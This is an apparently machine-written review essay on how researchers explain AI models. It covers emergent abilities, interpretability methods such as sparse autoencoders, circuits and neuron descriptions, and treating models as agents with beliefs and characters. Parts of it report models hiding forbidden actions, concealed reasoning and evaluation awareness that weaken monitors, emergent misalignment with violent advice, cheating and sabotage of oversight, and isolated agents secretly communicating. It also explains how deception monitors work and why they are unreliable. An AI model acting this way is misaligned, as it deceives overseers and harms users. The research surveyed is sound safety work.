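In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They described tasks on which models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the underlying skill might improve steadily and only the scoring make the improvement look sharp. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80%, the chance of a correct answer rises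 only from 0.1% to 11%. If the chance for each token then rises to 99%, the chance of a correct answer rises to 90%.

This explains some of the jumps. It doesn't explain all of them, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), because researchers have also seen sharp changes in measures without such a threshold.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained small networks from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size.

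A researcher who trains one network at each size could easily mistake a gradual rise in the chance of success for a threshold. If 30% of networks succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the typical result changes from failure to success, though the chance of success has only doubled. Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold, since no network with fewer than three layers learned the longer sums. But that threshold was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

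The point in training at which a model acquires an ability is also partly random. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models of five sizes, with ten random starting points for each size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different times, though earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smallest models never acquired it. The jumps coincided with changes in attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared. This intervention is better evidence than the timing alone that the change in attention patterns causes the jump.

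Sudden changes like these are compatible with a smooth scaling law. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that many jumps at different times can add up to a smooth curve. They separated the loss by example and by direction of movement in the weights, and found jumps that were hidden in the average loss. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, one of these jumps came from learning to carry. Similarly, the radioactivity of a lump of uranium fades smoothly, though each atom decays suddenly and at an unpredictable moment.

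Chance also complicates the finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, which Lourie and colleagues rely on in their work on small models. If that were always true, size and design would be conditionally irrelevant once the loss was known. The finding may hold for average scores on familiar tasks but fail for skills that models acquire in only some training runs. Training the largest models hundreds of times would cost too much, so most of the evidence about chance comes from small models, or from larger ones that researchers partly reset and retrained. It is therefore unclear how often two training runs of a leading model would produce different skills.

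## Features and circuits as units inside a trained network

An accurate forecast of a language model's arithmetic score does not explain how the model arrives at any particular answer. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find out by studying the computations inside trained networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) expect this research to give people more assurance about how AI systems will behave.

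Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers seem to know a language model at all three of Marr's levels, yet its abilities keep surprising them. Researchers lack a description coarser than the network's arithmetic but more specific than its training objective, and they need units to construct one.

### Neurons, features and circuits

The obvious candidate for a unit is the neuron, whose *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

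The leading explanation was *superposition*. On this view, a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons have room for three concepts:

| Concept present | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the layer can ignore negative readings. If A and B are both present, the readings for A and B each drop to 0.5. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only for concepts that rarely occur together.

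Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so it makes a poor unit, but the pattern of activations in each row of the table represents only one concept. A *feature* is such a pattern, a direction in activation space that corresponds to a single concept. Researchers don't agree on a more exact definition.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that looks for features in the first. It converts a layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

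x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where d₁ is the pattern for the first feature. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

A *circuit* is a small set of connected neurons or features that produces one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Dunefsky and Chlenski explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that features can be awkward to use in circuits because each one usually combines an enormous number of neurons, and tracing how one feature affects another means following all of them. A *transcoder* avoids this by using its own sparse features to imitate what a layer does to its input.

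All of these descriptions omit something. A feature leaves out which neurons carry the pattern, and a circuit leaves out every part of the network that someone judged irrelevant to the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder leaves out its reconstruction error, x − x̂, although the original network may use information in that error. The level of detail is also partly a choice, since an autoencoder with more features tends to split broad features into narrower ones.

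### Swapping activity between two runs

Finding a pattern that correlates with a concept doesn't show that the network uses that pattern. In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a test called an *interchange intervention*, which applies causal abstraction to neural networks.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x + y + z. A researcher thinks that it first works out S = x + y and then adds z, and that a certain group of neurons holds S. The test goes as follows:

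1. Run the network on 2 + 1 + 8 and record the group's activations.
2. Run it on 4 + 5 + 1, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the output.
4. Make the same swap in the proposed algorithm. S is 3 from the first sum and z is 1 from the second, so the algorithm predicts 4.

The numbers in this example give a different result for each of several rival hypotheses.

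| What the group of neurons holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 |
| Only y | 6 |
| Only x | 8 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 10 |
| The final total | 11 |

Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches, a measure called *interchange intervention accuracy*. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues used a version of the test on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights, as it judged whether a price fell between two limits. Their results supported an algorithm with two true-or-false variables, one for whether the price was above the lower limit and one for whether it was below the upper limit.

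A perfect score still doesn't establish that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that the test checks only the final output, so the intermediate variables may not behave as the algorithm requires.

### When the map does the work

The test depends on a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues proved in 2025 that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output has some set of activations that produces it.

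In the addition example, the map has to turn "S = 3, z = 1" back into activations after the swap. A sufficiently contrived map can produce whatever activations make the later layers output 4. That output then matches the algorithm's prediction, even if the network never computes x + y.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The untrained models couldn't do it, but with a flexible enough map, the algorithm for the task still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

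One reply is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues' later method uses a rotation, which re-expresses the activations along new axes before swapping some of them. A rotation can't look up answers or do arithmetic, so most of the computation has to come from the network. This method assumes that networks store information along straight directions, but some don't. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small networks that stored the items in a sequence by the size of the activations, with several items sharing the same directions. Sutter and colleagues see this as a dilemma, because nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

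Researchers can also test a map on inputs they didn't use to construct it. Adding three digits from 0 to 9 gives 1,000 possible problems. A map that has memorised 500 of them has no information about the other 500, whereas a map that has found where the network stores x + y should work for all of them. But a map that has itself learned to add can also pass this test.

A third check, fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network, deals with that case better. If the map scores just as well there, a high score on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. Sparse autoencoders need this check too, because when researchers fitted them to networks with random weights, the usual summary scores often failed to distinguish the results from those for trained networks.

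Together these checks answer much of the objection. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that a simple one does. If a simple map works on new inputs but fails on an untrained network, that is good evidence that the trained network implements the algorithm. The evidence is still weaker than it is for an adder in a processor, because engineers fixed the rule connecting voltages to 0s and 1s before anyone ran a test.

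### Several explanations of one network

In another 2025 study, Maxime Méloux, Silviu Maniu and colleagues asked whether the field's usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, using a network small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly on its own, and each circuit had on average more than 500 interpretations in terms of logic gates. When they started from algorithms instead of circuits, more than one algorithm passed the test, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network.

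Some of this variety is harmless. Suppose a neuron is active only when both of its inputs are active. If "active" means 1, the neuron computes AND. If "active" means 0, its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. Both accounts describe the same behavior with different labels.

Other differences between explanations matter more because they can lead to wrong predictions. If two neurons do the same job, a circuit that contains either one can perform the task alone. Someone who knows about only one of them will wrongly expect the network to fail when that neuron is disabled. In their later benchmark, Méloux and colleagues recommend disturbing the parts that an explanation leaves out, which can expose some of these omissions. This stricter test reduces the number of rival explanations, but not necessarily to one.

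An explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it correctly predicts the effects of the interventions someone cares about. But the lack of a unique explanation is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the network's own units. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, using the same data but different random starting points. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their 131,000 features. If most features were natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would lead us to expect more agreement, so many of them probably depend on the autoencoder as well as on the network.

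### How much the descriptions recover

A demanding test of a set of features is to run the model with them in place of its original parts. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in March 2025 with a form of transcoder. In a model with 18 layers, their largest replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token about half the time. To draw an exact circuit for a particular prompt, they had to add back the missing activity as unexplained error. When they used these circuit diagrams to study a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

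A feature's name can also be more specific than what the feature responds to. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God", which might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. Attempts to use features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

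These disappointments have revived interest in neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that he and Olah misread the neuron for cats and cars. He argues that it detects a V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car. It is easy to invent a common theme for any list after the fact, so this account needs the same kind of check as a flexible map. It does predict new cases. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

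Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related features during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why one neuron detects all three, but someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not have guessed "do it yourself".

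Estimates of the share of neurons that people can interpret have risen sharply. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything*, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, because both the models and the standards changed.

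Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured a model's performance instead of relying on judgements about meaning. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This increase is small but not negligible, since by the exponent in the 2020 scaling law it is roughly the effect of removing 30% of a model's weights.

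Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents describe individual neurons in words. Another model used each description to estimate how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. When they disabled a neuron and substituted these estimates for its strong activations, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. These results are much better evidence than a plausible label, but they cover one neuron at a time, with the rest of the network intact. If descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, small errors might add up or interact.

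Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still readable even though it was spread out.

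Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that this changes the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his objection that Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. Nanda also worries that the descriptions may be incomplete, because a neuron with a harmless description could contribute to something dangerous when active together with another. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

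Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because knowing what each part responds to is different from knowing how the parts work together. Every transistor in the 6502 has a simple description, but a complete list of those descriptions would not explain how the chip runs *Donkey Kong*. The recent results make neurons much more credible as units but provide less evidence about the circuits that neurons form.

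### Building networks with separable parts

If a trained network doesn't divide neatly into units, developers could try to train one that does. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed as much of the network as possible while keeping its performance on a simple task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

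One task was to close a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit could do the task with the rest of the network disabled, and the network failed without the circuit.

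The sparse models' circuits were clearer, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and clarity, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than leading models have.

A sparse network is not necessarily nearly decomposable, because its few links may not divide it into groups. Satvik Golechha and colleagues tested for such groups more directly in 2025. They divided networks into clusters and measured how much of the total connection strength lay inside clusters. Ordinary trained networks were highly entangled. Adding a penalty for links between clusters made the clusters more separate and the circuits smaller in image classifiers, small networks that did arithmetic, and language models. Training with such a penalty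 can therefore make networks nearly decomposable, at least at modest scales, but ordinary training doesn't reliably do so.

Changing a network's design can make its neurons easier to interpret without making its parts independent. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic changed the function that neurons apply to their inputs. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a plausible explanation rose from 35% to 60%, though the change may have made other features harder to find. Cammarata reports a larger effect in InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after he retrained a model of the same size on the same data, using later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. If this result holds in language models, making neurons interpretable may not reduce a model's ability the way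 making its weights sparse does.

### Full mechanisms or readable summaries

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its aim (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The team had long tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

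Part of the reason is urgency. Safety researchers often read a model's written reasoning to learn why it acted as it did. But Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey's team helps investigate why.

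Translating internal activity into text has proved easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. According to Anthropic, nobody can look up what the activations really mean, so the researchers count a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction.

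Researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the method's descriptions indicated that the model was treating a conversation as an evaluation, although its written output didn't mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with access to the method were better at working out what was wrong with a model trained to misbehave.

A description of this kind coarsely summarizes what the activations contain but doesn't explain how the network computes with them. It also depends on an extremely flexible map, since each half of the translator is a whole language model. The first model could write something plausible but false, as long as the text also contained enough information for the second to rebuild the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Anthropic now uses monitors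 based on tools like this in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

That limitation is one reason to keep looking for full mechanisms. A monitor can report signs of deception that its translator has learned to express, but the absence of a report is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Only a fairly complete account of the network could show that no other part affects the behaviour. Nanda's worry about completeness therefore supports the search for full mechanisms, though it also counts against claims to have found them.

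Cammarata adds that a network should become easier to understand as researchers explain more of it, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. He thinks that understanding a whole network may even be easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. He calls this highly speculative, and nobody has yet assembled individual neuron descriptions into a working account of a large model. But AI agents can now run the experiments, so the labour involved is a weaker objection than it was in 2023.

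The two programmes also depend on each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques. If researchers stopped developing methods that work directly on a network's parts, they would have fewer ways to tell when a fluent translation was wrong.

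## Treating a whole AI model as an agent with beliefs, goals and a character

Most people who use a language model know nothing about its neurons. They predict its answers by treating it as an agent that knows some things, tries to help and avoids certain subjects. This description replaces billions of weights with a few beliefs, goals and traits.

Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system the *intentional stance*. We work out which beliefs and goals it would make sense for the system to have, then expect it to do whatever would achieve those goals if the beliefs were true. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still expect it to save a threatened queen.

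Taking Dennett's stance doesn't commit anyone to thinking that the system really has beliefs. Murray Shanahan's essay *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, which is harmless because nobody would ask the watch to get it right next time. The essay urges more care with language models, which often behave like people but work very differently. Interpretationists, whose view is explained in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), go further than the stance requires. They hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On either position, how well such attributions predict what a model will do is a question for experiments.

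With enough invented beliefs and goals, someone could explain any behaviour after the fact. A useful attribution has to pass three tests:

1. Measured in one setting, it predicts behaviour in others.
2. It survives changes of wording that don't change the meaning.
3. When someone alters the belief, goal or trait, behaviour changes as the attribution implies.

### One belief, sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number could represent a model's belief. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked the model 16 questions, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision, such as whether to vote against a player. They estimated the model's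 degree of belief, z, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

If P is the chance that the model decides to act, their rule for decisions is

ln[P/(1 − P)] = α + β ln[z/(1 − z)].

The ratio of α to β sets the threshold, which is the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. Suppose the threshold is one third. If β is 1, a model acts 67% of the time when its belief is 50%, and 33% of the time when its belief is 20%. If β is 4, the figures are 94% and 6%. Weak models behaved more like the first case, and strong ones came closer to always acting above the threshold and never acting below it.

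For highly capable models, the estimated belief put 80–95% of pairs of answers in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. It did much worse for weak models. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. For the strongest models, predictions also stayed accurate for subjects and question types left out when fitting the rule.

They tested wording by presenting one decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above one third, or that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that would win two points or lose one. If the probability is p, the bet gains on average

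2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is positive when p is above one third. An agent that cares only about the average result should therefore switch at the same belief in all three versions. Weaker models often needed to be surer before they would bet. The strongest models showed little sign of this.

These results make "belief" a good coarse variable for one-off judgements about a stated case. A model could produce the same results without storing a belief anywhere, by assessing the facts afresh in the same way each time. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the method works for tasks with many steps.

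### Preferences as a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistent preferences. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and asked which the model would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

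where Φ converts the scaled difference in value into a probability. If the values differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

This ranking fitted larger models better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, whereas random choices would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's ranking also changed little when the researchers translated the questions, rephrased them, added typing errors or placed them after long software logs.

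The order of the options mattered when preferences were weak. GPT-4o then tended to pick the first option, labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the second, labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and they average over both orders. Averaging made the rankings fit better, but it would also do so if the models were just biased towards one letter. For these pairs, the ranking gives each option an even chance, although the order of the options may predict the answer almost perfectly.

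The models' free-form answers only partly matched their rankings. On questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option just over 60% of the time. The researchers also retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%, so the change extended well beyond the training examples. But the model's ranking was a poor guide to its free-form answers, which matched its top-ranked option only 37% of the time before retraining and 30% afterwards.

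### What models report about themselves

Questionnaires are an easier way to measure a trait, but the results often fail to predict behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires, then tasks that tested risk-taking, social bias, honesty and *sycophancy*, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

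Broad personality traits only weakly predict particular actions in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a specific task, and compared runs of the same model under slightly different settings. In the table, 1 means that self-reports predicted behaviour perfectly, and 0 means that they didn't predict it at all.

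| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation across separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the first two correlations matched or exceeded those found in people. A likely reason is that the model's earlier answers were still in its context. Across separate conversations, self-reports still predicted behaviour in the expected direction in only two of the 11 models. Assigning the models characters made their self-reports more stable but didn't make those reports predict behaviour in any of the other nine.

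The sycophancy result reflects more than poor self-knowledge. A run's sycophancy in one conversation had almost no correlation with its sycophancy in the other, so the run had no stable tendency to report. Implicit bias was extremely stable, but runs that stated a stronger intention to avoid it showed more of it. A researcher could use that pattern to forecast behaviour, but not by assuming that the model will act as it says it intends to.

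Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of the same model, so their results don't show whether a model that reports more caution than another is actually more cautious. The contrast with Smolin and Wilder's results still makes sense, because in that study the same patient record accompanies each of the 16 questions and keeps the belief steady, whereas nothing comparable keeps a model "agreeable" from one conversation to the next.

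### Changing a trait

Experiments that change a model's traits give stronger evidence that some traits are real units. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, and some of its answers expressed hostility to humanity, recommended violence or gave deceptive advice.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the rate of such answers as 50%, compared with 0% for models trained on secure code. The rate depends on the model and the questions, and Betley and colleagues' first report gave about 20% for GPT-4o on eight selected questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was also absent in a second control, where the training examples presented the insecure code as educational, so the code alone didn't cause the change.

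Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law, money or car maintenance also produced it. After training on wrong car advice, a model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after training, and from 2.1 million features identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. One of these, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misbehaving model they examined. Adding its pattern to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activations reduced it. Further training on about 200 harmless examples also removed the effect.

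This passes the third test convincingly, because one adjustment changed answers on many unrelated subjects in the expected direction. But bad habits don't always spread this widely. When Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misbehaviour.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns for other traits, such as flattery and making up facts. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) maps 53 traits in two open models. It classes a trait as a default if the model already shows it strongly, and as steerable if adding the right pattern to the model's activations brings it out.

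| Model | Default | Steerable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

Both models showed all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, by default. They differed most on general personality, where 16 of 19 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. A list of traits that works for one model may therefore not suit another. The AI judge that scored the traits was gpt-oss-20b itself, so the results are better for broad comparisons than for deciding how to classify any one trait.

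### Network, character or conversation

If a description in terms of beliefs and traits works, we still have to decide what it describes. The same network can answer as a patient teacher in one conversation and as a villain in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A false answer might therefore be a lie, a mistake or part of a role the model is playing.

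Three proposals make different predictions.

| Proposed unit | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The network | A trait measured in one conversation will appear in others that use the same network. |
| The conversation | Beliefs and goals will be consistent within a conversation but may differ between conversations. |
| The character | Many traits will change together when the character changes, and the same character will behave alike wherever it appears. |

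Some evidence supports treating the whole network as the agent. Implicit bias hardly varied between conversations, and training gives every copy of a network much the same factual knowledge. But sycophancy did vary, and no single set of goals fits both the teacher and the villain that a network can play.

Smolin and Wilder directly compared the network with the conversation. They had two models start reasoning about a case five separate times, then repeatedly asked for a probability from each starting point. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Evidence from one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions that followed another, but evidence from the same line usually worked better, so in these tests it was more useful to know both the network and the conversation than the network alone.

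Beckmann and Butlin describe a mechanism that supports treating the conversation as the unit. As a network reads or writes each token, it stores intermediate results for later steps, and these can include plans. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If a service switched to a different network halfway through the line, the new network would have the text but not the stored plan, and might choose another rhyme. The same network on another computer would rebuild nearly the same plan by rereading the text. The transcript therefore captures almost all of the conversation's state, but only for a given network.

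#### The network as author

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue for treating the character a model plays as the agent. On their account, a network that learns to predict text also learns to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear in the text, much as an author does. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. To predict how a training example will affect that behavior, they ask what sort of character would give the response in the example.

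This fits Betley and colleagues' controls. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes them for a class is not. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the network answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

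The account is less good at predicting the size of an effect. Bad medical advice could come from a malicious, ignorant or sarcastic character, and the account doesn't determine how much weight each possibility gets. Marks and colleagues also don't know how complete the account is. The network might have goals of its own and play the Assistant only when that serves them. The Assistant's traits could then predict everyday behaviour well but fail to predict behaviour in the situations that worry safety researchers.

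#### When the character shifts

A model's character can change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in activation space that measures how far a model is from its default Assistant character, and reports that models can drift away from that character in some ordinary conversations. Beckmann and Butlin describe one test in which a user gradually steered the discussion towards the model's own experience, and the model began to claim it was conscious. When the researchers limited how far its activations could move from the Assistant end, the claims disappeared.

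In the same work, models also played 275 roles, from librarian to demon. Four numbers accounted for 70% of the variation between the roles' average activations in Gemma 2 27B, though it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. A few numbers may therefore be enough to track a model's character roughly. It is less certain whether the characters are distinct or shade smoothly into one another.

Preferences also seem to depend on the character. Beckmann and Butlin cite work on an internal direction that measures how much a model favours a task. For the default Assistant, the measure was high for creative writing and low for writing a fraudulent email. When the model took on an "evil" character, it was high for the fraudulent email. If this holds generally, the question of what the network prefers is ambiguous unless the character is specified.

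Beckmann and Butlin also edited the stored activations from a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted away from the Assistant. They changed only the activations for the model's own earlier words and left the text alone. The model answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the edit, and called itself a language model in all ten trials after it. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a character persists partly through the activations stored during a conversation.

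Philosophers can describe such a shift in three ways: one agent may have changed its personality, a second agent may have replaced the first, or each character may be a single agent that appears in many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin think none of these is easy to dismiss. The new character can still use everything the old one learned, which suggests a single agent, but the sudden change of goals suggests two agents.

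Whether we treat the network, the conversation or the character as the agent matters less for predicting behaviour than it seems, because all three descriptions require us to know which network is running, what the conversation contains and which character is active. The network is the natural unit for questions about factual knowledge, the conversation for questions about a plan already under way, and the character for questions about whether a change in one trait will spread to others. Prediction alone may not determine who deserves moral consideration or blame.

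### Groups of agents

Developers now run many AI agents on the same task. Treating each agent as independent assumes that the agents don't interact, or interact only as weakly as the rooms in Simon's example. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

Agents can also fail together without communicating. Suppose three copies of a model check a report, and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only one error in 1,000. If they all find the same errors hard to see, all three miss one in ten, and the extra copies add nothing. More generally, if the results of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, an average over n agents is only as informative as an average over

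n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 1,200 agents are worth about ten.

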